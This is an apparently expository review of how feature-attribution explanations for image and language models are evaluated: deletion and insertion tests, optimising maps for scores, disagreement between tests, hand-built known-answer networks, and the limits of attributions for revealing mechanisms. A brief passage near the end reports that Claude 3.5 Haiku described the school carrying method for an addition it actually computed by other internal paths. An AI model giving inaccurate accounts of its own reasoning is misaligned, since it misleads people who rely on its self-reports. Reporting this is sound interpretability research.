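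*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) presents the other trained method, AHA, which optimises smooth versions of both the deletion and insertion areas. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels would let the network exploit fine-grained artefacts that target the classifier's weaknesses. They therefore rank larger regions during training, vary their size and position at random, and penalise isolated peaks in the map.

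### Does the best score mean the best explanation?

Optimising a map for the insertion and deletion areas makes sense if those areas define faithfulness, because a map with better areas is then more faithful and there is no reason to prefer a method that gets worse ones. Someone who refuses to optimise for the test must believe that faithfulness includes something the test doesn't measure, but then they shouldn't use the test to rank LIME against Grad-CAM either. Møller and colleagues argue for optimising only if faithfulness as defined by these curves is desirable.

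One weakness of this argument is that there isn't a single test to optimise. Picard and colleagues show that, for linear models, the best ranking depends on the replacement. Optimisers that use different replacements can therefore produce different rankings, each the best in its own test, and the scores can't show which replacement suits the user's purpose.

The more serious objection is that the optimiser may find a pattern that drives the network's output without reflecting how the network handled the original photograph. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows this with an unconstrained optimisation of the model's output, which got the highest insertion areas in the study. When the same process started from an all-black picture, it made convolutional networks output the requested class for 92.8% to 100% of the targets. A black picture contains no evidence for any class, so the process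 must have created the pattern. The maps from this optimisation had worse deletion areas than those from nearly every other method, so a researcher who ran both tests would have had a warning. Ra-NEM and AHA train or score on both tests, which should make this failure less likely.

*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?* (Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2024) supports the objection with a method called SHAPE, whose maps people can't read. The maps often consist of blotches scattered over the photograph. On ResNet101, SHAPE had an insertion area of 0.844 and a deletion area of 0.088, better than RISE's 0.788 and 0.150. RISE did better on both tests for VGG16, and each method did better on one test for ResNet50. SHAPE beat Grad-CAM on both tests for all three networks. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the tests are unreliable and that people need to assess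 the maps.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. An unreadable map is implausible, but it can still be faithful, because a network may well rely on scattered details. SHAPE also isn't fitted to the tests. It covers the photograph with random masks, as RISE does, and gives each pixel the average fall in the network's score when a mask hides it. Suppose each pixel stays visible with probability p, and let V be the average score when a given pixel is visible (its RISE attribution) and H the average when it is hidden. The overall average, p·V + (1 − p)·H, is the same for every pixel, so a pixel with a higher V must have a lower H, and so a larger fall. With the same masks and enough of them, SHAPE and RISE would rank the pixels identically, so it's hardly surprising that they get similar test scores. SHAPE's maps presumably look different because its masks hide 90% of the picture, and because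 of chance.

Better evidence comes from scoring a map with a replacement that its training never used. Møller and colleagues trained versions of Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt with a single replacement each. The version trained only on noise scored 0.465 on the usual test, which uses blur and zeros. That is almost the same as the 0.468 from training on all three replacements, and still ahead of every other method. Its maps can't have been fitted to blur or zeros specifically. The high score could still come from something the three replacements have in common, such as the confusing shapes that scattered holes make, and the result covers only one network.

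Schinagl and colleagues also scored AHA with ROAD, which fills in removed pixels from their neighbours. AHA still came first, with a difference of 0.555 between the two removal orders, compared with 0.543 for the next best of the four methods. On another measure, which accounts for the size of the attributions, it came second to MDA, which searches separately for each photograph.

They also applied maps made for one vision transformer to another. A map that relied on one network's quirks should lose much of its score on a different network. AHA lost 9% in one direction and 5.5% in the other, while MDA lost 24% and 14%, so MDA's maps seem to depend more on the particular network. But an AHA map made for the wrong network still scored 0.650, more than the 0.624 of an MDA map made for the right one. Perhaps both networks rely on much the same parts of each photograph. Even so, a high score is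 little evidence of what is peculiar to one network.

In another experiment in *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl and colleagues retrained a classifier after adding a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses. They applied the AHA network they had trained for the original classifier to the retrained one. Its first maps highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. The maps shifted towards the circle only after a few steps of further optimisation against the retrained classifier. In this case, optimising the test score for the individual photograph made the explanation more accurate, while the map the network predicted from its earlier training looked sensible but was wrong.

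Hase and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They accept optimising comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but only for models trained on masked inputs. This training removes some of the easiest ways to get a high score, but a search can still find unusual combinations of words that random masking rarely produced.

### Comparing scores between models

A model that relies on one feature can get better scores than a model that relies on many, even when both have perfectly correct attributions. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Normalized AOPC*. For short Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, they tried every order of removing the words and recorded the best and worst average fall in the model's output. The best possible value averaged about 0.8 for one model and 0.3 for another, so an attribution that scores 0.25 is nearly perfect for the second model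 and poor for the first.

Their remedy is to rescale each score A by the lowest and highest values that any ranking could get for the same model and input:

normalised score = (A − A_low) / (A_high − A_low)

The result is 0 for the worst ranking and 1 for the best. Trying every order is feasible only for very short texts, since even 12 words can be ordered in 479 million ways. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues adapt the beam search of Zhou and Shah. If the search keeps B partial rankings, a text of N words takes about B·N² model runs. With B = 5, a text of 100 words took about a minute on a fast graphics processor, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. Models trained to classify news articles needed B = 1,000 before the limits stabilized.

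Normalising the scores often changed which model scored higher. In one comparison on the short Yelp reviews, a model scored 0.61 against another's 0.51 before normalisation, and 0.69 against 0.84 afterwards. The ranking of attribution methods for any one model mostly stayed the same. On longer Yelp reviews, for example, the rank correlation between the ordinary and normalised sufficiency values was 0.97 for methods but 0.47 for models. Researchers who compare methods on a single model can therefore usually skip the extra computation.

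Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compare unnormalised scores across models, and warned that these studies' conclusions may be wrong. Several of the studies propose ways of training or designing models to be easier to explain. If a new training method makes a model rely on fewer words, the comprehensiveness score can rise even though the attributions are no more accurate.

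One of the eleven is by Hase and colleagues, whose search results allow a rough correction. Training on masked inputs lowered LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ from 52.0 points to 36.3, but it also lowered the best value Parallel Local Search found, from 72.8 to 47.8. LIME therefore reached 71% of the best known value for the ordinary models and 76% for the models trained on masked inputs. This ignores the lower limit, and the search may have missed the true maximum, but it suggests that LIME's score fell more because the models changed than because its explanations got worse.

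Normalisation doesn't settle the dispute about optimising, because the upper limit comes from a search for the best-scoring order. If that order scores well by disrupting the model with strange fragments of text, a faithful attribution will score below 1 for not matching it. Normalisation also wouldn't detect the wrapper of Hsia and colleagues, which already gives its chosen rationales nearly the highest values possible.

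## Do the tests agree with each other and with known answers?

Two attribution methods can pick out entirely different words for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) gave this problem its usual name. In an example from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), a language model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive. Attention weights pick out "gorgeous" and "seductive", while the gradient picks out "a" and "movie". Most readers would prefer the attention weights, but only because those words look more plausible. Researchers use deletion, insertion and similar tests to settle such disagreements on better grounds than plausibility. That works only if the tests mostly agree with one another, or with the right answer where it is known.

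### Agreement between tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett and colleagues (2020) correlated the scores that different tests gave to the same attribution maps. According to *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024), they found that the scores depended heavily on whether removed pixels were replaced with zeros or random noise, and on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first. The tests were all meant to measure accuracy, but they seemed to measure different things.

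Gevaert and colleagues repeated the comparison with 14 tests and more than a dozen attribution methods. They used 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets, which ranged from handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels to photographs of 224 × 224. Most pairs of tests had low correlations, as Tomsett and colleagues had found, but the details of a test mattered less than in the earlier study. On ImageNet, deletion scores that used the average colour as the replacement had a correlation of 0.87 with those that used blur and 0.85 with those that used random values. For insertion, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.54.

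This seems to contradict Picard and colleagues, who found that the replacement could greatly change the ranking of methods. But Gevaert and colleagues computed their correlations for each method separately and then averaged them. Changing the replacement can leave the same photographs scoring well for each method and still change which method scores best overall.

They also measured how consistently each test ranks the methods from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Most tests had rather low values, so the top-ranked method in a comparison based on a few dozen images may have come first by chance.

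The largest comparison is LATEC, presented in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* by Klein, Lüth and colleagues. It covers 17 attribution methods and 20 tests, 11 of them for faithfulness. It uses images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (objects represented as sets of points in space), with three datasets and three networks for each. Among the methods, DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT over several reference inputs, and Expected Gradients does much the same for Integrated Gradients. Here are some of the faithfulness ranks for images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst.

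| Method | Removing squares | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD | Infidelity | Mean of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Expected Gradients | 8 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 5.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 10 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 9.3 |
| LIME | 16 | 17 | 17 | 10 | 16 | 14.7 |

A method's rank can depend heavily on which test is used. Integrated Gradients ranks first on deletion but twelfth on ROAD, even though both tests remove pixels in order of attribution. Occlusion ranks third on a test that removes whole squares but fifteenth on deletion.

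Klein and colleagues checked whether the tests' ranks for each method varied less than random ranks would. On images, the ranks did so in 44% of cases on average, at a significance level where chance alone would produce about 10%. The tests therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but in most cases the agreement wasn't clearly better than random. The tests agreed about Expected Gradients in all nine combinations of dataset and network, about Kernel SHAP in seven, and about occlusion in none. Agreement doesn't always mean a method did well, since the tests mostly ranked Kernel SHAP low.

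Klein and colleagues recommend trying Expected Gradients first because it ranks consistently high for faithfulness and for stability under small changes to the input. The suggestion is reasonable, but averaging ranks weights all 11 tests equally, and several of them are similar in that they remove features in order of attribution. Infidelity, which checks the sizes of the attributions, counts only once, and it ranks Expected Gradients eleventh. The best of the 17 methods could still be unfaithful because, as Klein and colleagues point out, they compared methods with each other and did not try to establish how faithful any of them is.

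### From one dataset to another

DeepSHAP takes much more computation than DeepLIFT, so a developer might want to know whether the extra computation is worthwhile. Gevaert and colleagues counted the images on which each method did better. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the images in most tests. The difference was much smaller on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and on handwritten digits DeepLIFT did better on most images in almost every test. The researchers conclude that one should rerun the tests for each new use.

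Klein and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that rankings usually carry over between datasets and between networks. I think the two results are compatible. Gevaert and colleagues found the big reversals between tiny images and large ones, and they too saw fewer differences among their three collections of large photographs. Klein and colleagues limit their claim to data of similar size and character, and they make an exception for Grad-CAM and its relatives, whose ranks changed more from one network to another.

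Klein and colleagues found that a method's rank can change completely from one kind of data to another. LIME had the worst mean faithfulness rank of 17 methods on images, but the best of 14 on point clouds. They attribute the poor result on images partly to the difficulty of choosing good patches for each image, which LIME needs. LIME also came last on the deletion and insertion tests, below Grad-CAM, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues reported in 2018 that LIME did slightly better than Grad-CAM on both tests for ResNet50.

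### Language models against random words

Basu and Chakraborty compare each rationale with random ones of the same length. They keep the fifth of the tokens with the highest attributions, remove the rest, and compute how much of the model score survives:

retention = [f(rationale) − f(empty text)] / [f(x) − f(empty text)]

In the worked example, the film phrase scores 0.78, "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone score 0.72, and an empty text scores 0.50. Retention is the two words' gain over the empty text divided by the full phrase's gain, which is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. The calculation is repeated with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the rationale beats, so a rationale no better than chance has a win rate of about 50%. Because the random sets undergo the same removal, any damage that removal does to every text alike cancels out.

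They used two kinds of removal. One deletes the tokens, and the other puts pieces of other texts from the same dataset in their place, after filtering out words that indicate a label. They tested attention weights and gradients on seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, with four English tasks and six other languages. These are four of the win rates, where e-SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another and IMDb consists of long film reviews:

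| Model, task and method | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDb, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The first row has the largest gap, 44 percentage points. With deletion, attention looks slightly better than the gradient for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, but with replacement it looks worse than chance, while the gradient hardly changes. Such large gaps are unusual, and the median gap for attention was 1.7 points across the 21 combinations of model and task with short texts. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on short texts, and replacement usually gave the higher one on long reviews. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it badly, whereas replacement keeps the review at its natural length.

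Replacement is also flawed, because the new words may carry evidence. If "slow" and "familiar" fill the gaps around "gorgeous" and "seductive", the rationale has to outweigh them too. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge this and recommend reporting both figures. When the two are close, as they are for Qwen, the result is more believable.

With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 English combinations, and 14 of those involved the gradient. Basu and Chakraborty call these cases "anti-faithful". The term is too strong for some of them, since nine are within five points of 50% and the published margins of error run from about two to six points. The term clearly fits others. GPT-2's gradient on e-SNLI had a win rate of 29.5%, and in four short film reviews that Basu and Chakraborty examined, the gradient chose words such as "a" and "uses" and did worse than every random set with both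 kinds of removal. Raw sufficiency values would not have revealed this without a random ranking for comparison.

Win rates also depend on the wording of the prompt. With three versions of the e-SNLI prompt, the gradient's win rates on GPT-2 were 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6%. GPT-2 was right about a third of the time on this three-way task, so these attributions are for predictions about as accurate as guessing. Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates with how well the rationales matched words that people had marked as evidence, and found a correlation close to zero for the three models they checked.

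### Keeping the same amount of text

Other tests for language models keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, rather than cutting the text at a fixed length. They then measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Huang and Chan noticed that these tests favour methods with high average attributions, because they keep more of the text.

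The paper that introduces Grad-ELLM reports how many words each attribution method kept when tested on film reviews with Llama 3.1. Random attributions kept 80 words on average, Grad-ELLM kept 62, and six other methods kept between 8 and 21. On the sufficiency version of the test, where higher is better, Grad-ELLM scored 0.138 and random attributions scored 0.132, while none of the other six exceeded 0.089. A model given 80 words of a review will usually reproduce its original output better than one given eight, regardless of which words they are.

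Their correction raises every attribution s_i to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/d) · Σ_i s_i^α = π

For example, attributions of 0.81 and 0.09 keep 45% of the words on average. With α = ½, they become 0.9 and 0.3, which keep 60%. The order stays the same, and any two methods now keep the same number of words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

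The correction worked for sufficiency, where random attributions fell to last place on average for both models in the main comparison, Llama and Mistral. It worked less well for the comprehensiveness version, which removes words with these probabilities instead of keeping them. On Llama, random attributions still beat three of the eight real methods on average, and on short film reviews with Mistral they beat all eight, so removing the same number of words can evidently still do different amounts of damage.

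Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Llama comes from one dataset, BoolQ, where it scored 2.40. A score above 1 means the altered prompt changed the output more than a completely blank prompt did, so such a score is hard to interpret as a measure of evidence. Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55 over the other four datasets, slightly below attention weights at 0.57. On an ordinary insertion test, it beat only random attributions and ReAGent. Huang and Chan explain that Grad-ELLM gives many words similar attributions, so a little noise can change their order.

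### A network written by hand

When tests disagree, we can only find out which is right by trying them where the answer is known. Training a network on data in which certain features determine the label isn't enough to give a known answer, because the network may not use all of those features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects both in the middle and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the ones in the middle. Anyone who assumed that it used all the objects would have judged an attribution wrong for correctly leaving those out.

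Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights themselves. Their main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights. It receives an image of coloured patches on a plain background, counts the pixels of each colour and names the commonest. For a target colour with red, green and blue values R, G and B, it detects a pixel with

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

where I_R(r) is 1 if r equals R and 0 for any other whole number, and likewise for green and blue. C is 1 only if all three match. Every pixel of the winning colour counts equally for the answer, every pixel of another patch counts against it, and the background counts for nothing.

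Each attribution was scored on precision (the share of it that falls on pixels that matter) and recall (the share of the true importance it captures). It passed if its F1 score, which combines the two, was at least 0.5.

| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and occlusion | With the true background colour as the reference | With black as the reference |
| LIME | With patches from two segmentation programs | With patches from a third |
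| DeepSHAP | When the sign of the attribution was ignored | When positive and negative pixels were scored separately |
| Grad-CAM | On positive pixels, against a blurred answer key | Cannot show negative pixels |

Most of the methods could find the relevant pixels, but often only with the right settings. Integrated Gradients passed when its reference colour was the background colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed when it was black, though most people would have trouble telling the two apart. Whether this counts as a failure of the method is debatable, because the answer key treats a pixel as absent when it has the background colour, while Integrated Gradients with a black reference measures contributions relative to black. But a user with an ordinary network doesn't know the right reference colour.

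Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the usual tests would have ranked the methods correctly on two versions of the network. One ignores any colour it wasn't built for. The other has extra channels with random connections that disturb the count whenever such a colour appears, to imitate a trained network's erratic response to unfamiliar inputs. One of the tests, sensitivity-n, is a form of faithfulness correlation that removes random sets of n pixels. These are the rank correlations between each test's ranking and the true one.

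| Test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Disturbed by unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion was useless on the second network. This fits Picard and colleagues' finding that most of the area under an insertion curve comes from pictures unlike the training data. Even on the first network, insertion and deletion were only moderately good guides. This may be partly because they use only the order of the pixels, while the F1 score also depends on the sizes of the attributions. Sensitivity-n uses the sizes too, and it did best on both networks.

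### Planted features and assembled texts

A less artificial approach is to alter real images. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou and colleagues (2022) added known features to a training dataset so that the model had to learn from them, then measured how much of each attribution fell on those features.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, object that the result depends on the shape of the planted features. They made two altered versions of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One has square watermarks showing the class number, and the other has horizontal stripes encoding it in binary, so class 40 gets stripes in the fourth and sixth of seven bands. They also designed two attribution methods to exploit these shapes, one producing squares and the other averaging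 over whole bands. Each method put more than 90% of its attribution on the planted features in the dataset it was designed for, and 60% or less on those in the other dataset.

On the watermarked images, the method that draws squares also did best in ROAD when a large share of the pixels was missing. On the original photographs, it did worst of the four methods compared. Li and colleagues found that the relative performance of Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP also differed between the two datasets. This is a good argument against choosing a method because it came first on planted features. It's a weaker argument against using planted features to find failures, since missing a watermark the model depends on is a failure however the method does on other images.

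Gevaert and colleagues used a related test that needs no retraining. An adversarial patch is a small pattern, designed using the model's gradients, that changes the prediction when pasted onto a photograph. Since the patch caused the change, a good attribution should highlight it. Methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM, did best on this test, while methods with fine-grained maps tended to score better on deletion. The patch test is imperfect because the model may have needed only a few of the patch's pixels, and a method that highlights any sharp, high-contrast pattern would do well without being faithful.

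For text, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, joined together passages from different classes. A typical input has two positive and two negative sentences in random order, and the attribution has to explain the score for "positive". Positive attributions should then fall in the positive sentences and negative ones in the others. The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution that does so, after adjusting for sentence length, and chance gives about 0.5. Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on three versions of DistilBERT, a small language model:

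| Method | Short reviews | Long reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Gradient SHAP is another name for Expected Gradients, which did very well in LATEC, while LIME did badly there on images. The two studies used different data, models and tests, so neither result refutes the other. But a developer who applied LATEC's recommendation for images to text might have got attributions no better than chance.

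The plain gradient's failure is easier to understand, because Mariotti and colleagues averaged the slopes over all the numbers in a word's embedding, and the sign of that average need not show whether the word supports the class. TextFocus depends on the sign, so the gradient scores badly on something it was never suited to show. TextFocus is also lenient, because a method that highlighted only commas would get a perfect score if the commas were in the right sentences. Some reviews labelled positive contain complaints, which would make a correct attribution look partly wrong.

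Mariotti and colleagues did not run the deletion or insertion tests on the same texts, so the evidence on whether those tests predict the right answer comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues' hand-built networks.

### Are these models too simple?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones and that they covered only image networks without attention layers. They argue, however, that people present attribution methods as working for any network of a given type. Failure on one such network, however simple, disproves that claim. A method that passes could still fail on other networks.

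A user wants to know whether a method works on one particular network, so its failure on an unusual one may not matter. The hand-built colour detector is quite unusual. It works as intended for whole-number colours, but Integrated Gradients also passes through the values in between. For orange, (255, 127, 0), with the background colour as the reference, the formulas that Zhang and colleagues give imply that the detector outputs zero until the last 0.3% of the path, then climbs to 1. A calculation with 100 evenly spaced steps could easily miss most of that climb. Few trained classifiers would react so sharply to a change of one brightness level in a single pixel.

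The right answer is less certain for more realistic models, as with the network that ignored the central objects. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a classifier with a dead strip. It is a useful compromise because it behaves much like an ordinary classifier, yet the right answer for the strip is certain. Grad-CAM failed on this classifier but passed in AttributionLab, so known-answer tests can disagree with each other too.

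I would argue that the cause of a method's failure matters most. Grad-CAM failed on the dead strip because of a step that it takes in every network, and Integrated Gradients depends on its reference input by definition. Someone with a large trained model should worry about failures like these, which come from the method itself, but probably not about a failure caused by a detector that responds to exactly one shade of orange.

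### Randomising the weights

The parameter randomisation check of Adebayo and colleagues avoids this objection, because it starts from the real network and tests whether an attribution changes when random numbers replace the weights. Comparing the two attributions by eye can mislead, because many heat maps show only the size of an attribution, so a pixel that went from strongly positive to strongly negative would look the same.

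Gevaert and colleagues ran the check on eight datasets and failed a method if the rank correlation between the two attributions was above 0.2 or below −0.2. Guided Backpropagation failed on every dataset, as expected from Adebayo and colleagues' results, while the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had low correlations on all of them. ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over regions of the image, did worse than their inventors had reported. ScoreCAM had previously passed only a visual inspection, and XRAI had passed on handwritten digits. XRAI passed on digits again, but both methods failed on many of the other datasets.

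Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the task affects the outcome, and the finding that the result can depend on the dataset supports them. If every picture shows only a digit on a black background, a map might highlight the digit before and after randomisation for reasons that have little to do with the weights.

Gevaert and colleagues also describe two later criticisms of the check. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that randomising only some of the layers still leaves channels with high activations likely to contribute strongly to the output. A faithful attribution might therefore change little, so Gevaert and colleagues randomised the whole network. Hedström and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the check favours noisy methods. Two unrelated lists of random numbers have a rank correlation close to zero, so a method that ignored the network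 and returned new random numbers each time would pass.

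## What can highlighted inputs reveal about a model's internal mechanism?

An attribution could pass every test described so far without showing how the model works inside. Many methods give the same attributions for any two models that produce the same outputs for every input, even if the models compute those outputs differently. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and treat it as a requirement. They argue that attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, which doesn't depend on how the network is built. They also think attributions shouldn't differ just because training arrived at different weights that compute the same function.

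The gradient of a function is the same however a model calculates the function. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad share this property because they are computed from gradients. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP also have it because they use only the model's outputs.

1. The method computes its attribution from the model's input-output function f alone.
2. Two models with the same f therefore get the same attribution for every input.
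3. Models with different mechanisms can have the same f.
4. The attribution therefore can't show which of those mechanisms a model uses.

Collecting more attributions doesn't help, because step 2 covers every input.

### Two adders

Two programs can add whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. One looks up the answer in a table with an entry for each of the 10,000 possible pairs. The other adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if necessary, and then adds the tens digits. Both return 95 for 36 + 59.

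The features are the four digits, and a missing digit is replaced with zero. Removing the 3 turns the problem into 6 + 59, which lowers the sum by 30. Occlusion and Shapley values both give the digits 3, 6, 5 and 9 attributions of 30, 6, 50 and 9. These numbers are the same for both programs, so we can't tell from them whether a program uses a table or a carry.

Explaining only the tens digit of the answer also doesn't show whether a program carries, even though the carry affects that digit. The digit is 9, of which 3 comes from the first number's tens digit, 5 from the second's, and 1 from the carry, which depends on both ones digits, 6 and 9. Shapley values split the carry equally, giving 0.5 to each ones digit. Someone who learned addition at school might take those two halves as a sign of carrying, but the lookup program gets the same four attributions because its stored answers have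 the same tens digits.

### Methods that depend on the internals

Step 1 doesn't hold for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) or attention weights, which both depend on the network's internals. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, attributions that violate implementation invariance may carry information about the architecture. Extracting that information is difficult.

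The two networks that Sundararajan and colleagues use against LRP are simple enough to check by hand:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g produce equal outputs for every input and differ only in whether they subtract 1 after the first ReLU (f) or before it (g). At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. Integrated Gradients with a reference input of zero gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of (1.5, −0.5) in both networks. LRP's basic rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g.

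LRP does respond to the difference, but a reader can't tell from (2, −1) where the network subtracts the 1. A network that computes ⅔x₁ − x₂, with no ReLU and no constant, also gets (2, −1) at this input. The randomisation check has a similar limit. It can show that a map depends on the weights, but not that anyone could read the mechanism from the map.

Attention weights are part of the model's computation. If the "=" sign in an addition problem had large attention weights on both numbers, the network could be moving information from the numbers to the "=" position, where it produces the answer. The weights wouldn't show what information moves or what the network does with it.

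### What a rationale leaves out

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A sensible rationale would be the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced some of the steps between those words and the answer, and the rationale contains almost none of them.

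The prompt doesn't contain the word "Texas", but the model represented Texas internally as an intermediate step in producing the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Highlighting parts of the prompt could not show the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is its capital, because those facts are stored in the model's weights.

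The rationale also doesn't show how the model combines the words. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the internal representation of Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed a representation that promotes naming a capital, it gave completions that weren't capitals. The two words therefore affect the output in different ways, which a rationale can't show because it only lists them.

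Redundancy is also hard to see from highlighted inputs. The model used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas, and both routes start from the same highlighted word. If the prompt had said "Dallas, Texas", either name might have been enough to produce the answer, as in the OR function, and a short rationale might have included only one.

### Models that select their own rationale

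Some systems build the rationale into the model by having a selector pick part of the input and a predictor produce the output from that part alone. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) cites a 2020 method by Sarthak Jain and colleagues that ensures faithfulness this way, giving a model access only to the features that an explanation method identified as important.

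This guarantees that words outside the rationale had no direct effect on the predictor. But they may have affected the selector, which reads the whole input and can determine the answer by itself. If the two parts train together on film reviews, the selector could classify the whole review, then pass on a full stop if it is positive and a comma if it is negative. The predictor would only have to learn what each mark means. L2X similarly encoded a handwritten digit in the position of a single pixel.

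A full stop would at least make people suspicious. A selector that recognised a review as negative from its sarcasm and then passed on the word "slow" would be harder to notice. The rationale would look reasonable and the predictor would use it, but it would omit the sarcasm that determined the classification. Training the selector and predictor separately removes the pressure to develop a code, though the selector may still choose words to fit a label it has already predicted. Even if the selector leaks nothing, the rationale shows only what the predictor received, and the predictor could process it the way either adder does.

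### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

Anthropic's researchers also studied how Haiku computes 36 + 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the network's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Many of the substitute's units respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers call the units "features", although they are parts of the model, not the input. The largest substitute for Haiku has 30 million units, of which about 235 are active for an average token.

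For each prompt, the method adds corrections that make the substitute's output match the original model's exactly. It holds the attention weights fixed and computes how much each active unit contributes to later ones, producing a graph of steps from the prompt to the answer. The researchers simplify the graph, partly by hand, and test it by changing the corresponding values in the original model.

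For 36 + 59, the graph has parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another finds the last digit, using units that act like a small lookup table and map a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 to a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths produce 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by suppressing parts of it. When they suppressed the units for "ends in 6", the model output 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the units for the rough size of the two numbers did not affect the last-digit path. The account isn't exact, though, since suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 when, by the same reasoning, it should have given 92.

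Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got the answer. Its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, rather than the paths the researchers had found.

An attribution that highlighted 36 and 59 would be correct, because changing either number changes the sum. But it would be just as correct for the lookup program and the carrying program, so we could not learn anything about the parallel paths from it.

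A pattern of errors can be good evidence about mechanism, because real models with different mechanisms rarely agree on every input. For example, an adder that combines a rough size with an exact last digit would probably be wrong by exactly 10 now and then, which a complete table never is. But to use this evidence, someone first has to propose the candidate mechanisms and work out which errors each would make. An attribution for one correct answer doesn't help much with either task.

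### Patching internal values

Activation patching tests internal steps more directly. It first runs the model on the original prompt. It then runs the model on an altered prompt and stores the values that the model's internal parts produce. A third run uses the original prompt with one part's value replaced by the stored value from the second run. If the answer changes, that part carries information that differs between the prompts and affects the output.

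Patching can distinguish the two adders. In the carrying program, copying the carry from 31 + 52, which is 0, into the calculation of 36 + 59 changes the answer from 95 to 85. The lookup program has no carry to replace.

Researchers use such experiments to find circuits, small sets of internal parts that account for a model's performance on a task. Patching each part separately takes many runs, so people often approximate the results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares two of these approximations, EAP-IG and RelP, on six tasks and five models. EAP-IG essentially applies Integrated Gradients to internal parts, with the altered prompt as the reference input, and RelP uses LRP's rules instead.

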